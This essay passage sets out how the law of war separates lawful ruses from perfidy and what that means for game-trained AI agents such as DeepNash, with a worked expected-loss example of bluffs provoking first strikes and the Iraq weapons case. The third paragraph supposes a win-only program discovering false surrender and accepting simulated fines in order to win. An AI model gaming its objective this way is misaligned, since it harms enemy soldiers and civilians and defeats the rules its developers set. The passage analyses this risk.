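The law of war allows most of the deception that Stratego involves. Article 37 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. DeepNash's bluff of passing off a Scout as a Marshal would count as a ruse, as would a column of dummy tanks.

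The same article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means falsely inviting the enemy to trust in a protection under the law of war. Soldiers commit perfidy if they pretend to surrender and then open fire, or disguise themselves as civilians to get close enough to attack. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it also regards killing or wounding by perfidy as unlawful.

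A program trained only to win could discover perfidy by itself, just as it could discover spoofing in a market simulator. An enemy who obeys the law will hold fire when soldiers raise a white flag, so a false surrender would be one of the most effective bluffs in the simulator. Most of the harm comes later, when the enemy stops accepting real surrenders, and a simulation that ends with the battle would not count it. Developers would have to forbid perfidy outright, since a program might accept a simulated fine in order to win.

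Lawful bluffs carry a different danger. In a military crisis, an opponent who believes a threat may attack first rather than back down like a poker player who folds.

Suppose one country mobilises its army as a bluff, and its rival must decide whether to wait or strike first. Striking starts a war in which the rival loses 10. Waiting means losing nothing if the mobilisation is a bluff, but 30 if an attack is coming. If the rival thinks the probability of an attack is r, its expected loss from waiting is 30r, so striking first is better when r is above 1/3. A more convincing bluff raises r, so it can make war more likely. A program that had learned from poker to make its threats as believable as possible would have learned the wrong strategy here, unless its simulator included the rival's option to strike first.

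A threat may also reach someone other than its target. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, reported in 2004 that Saddam Hussein had kept it unclear whether he had them, partly to deter Iran. The United States took this ambiguity as a sign that he still had chemical and biological weapons, and gave them as a main reason for invading. To practise for this, an agent would need a simulator with at least two audiences, each with its own fears and possible responses to the bluff.
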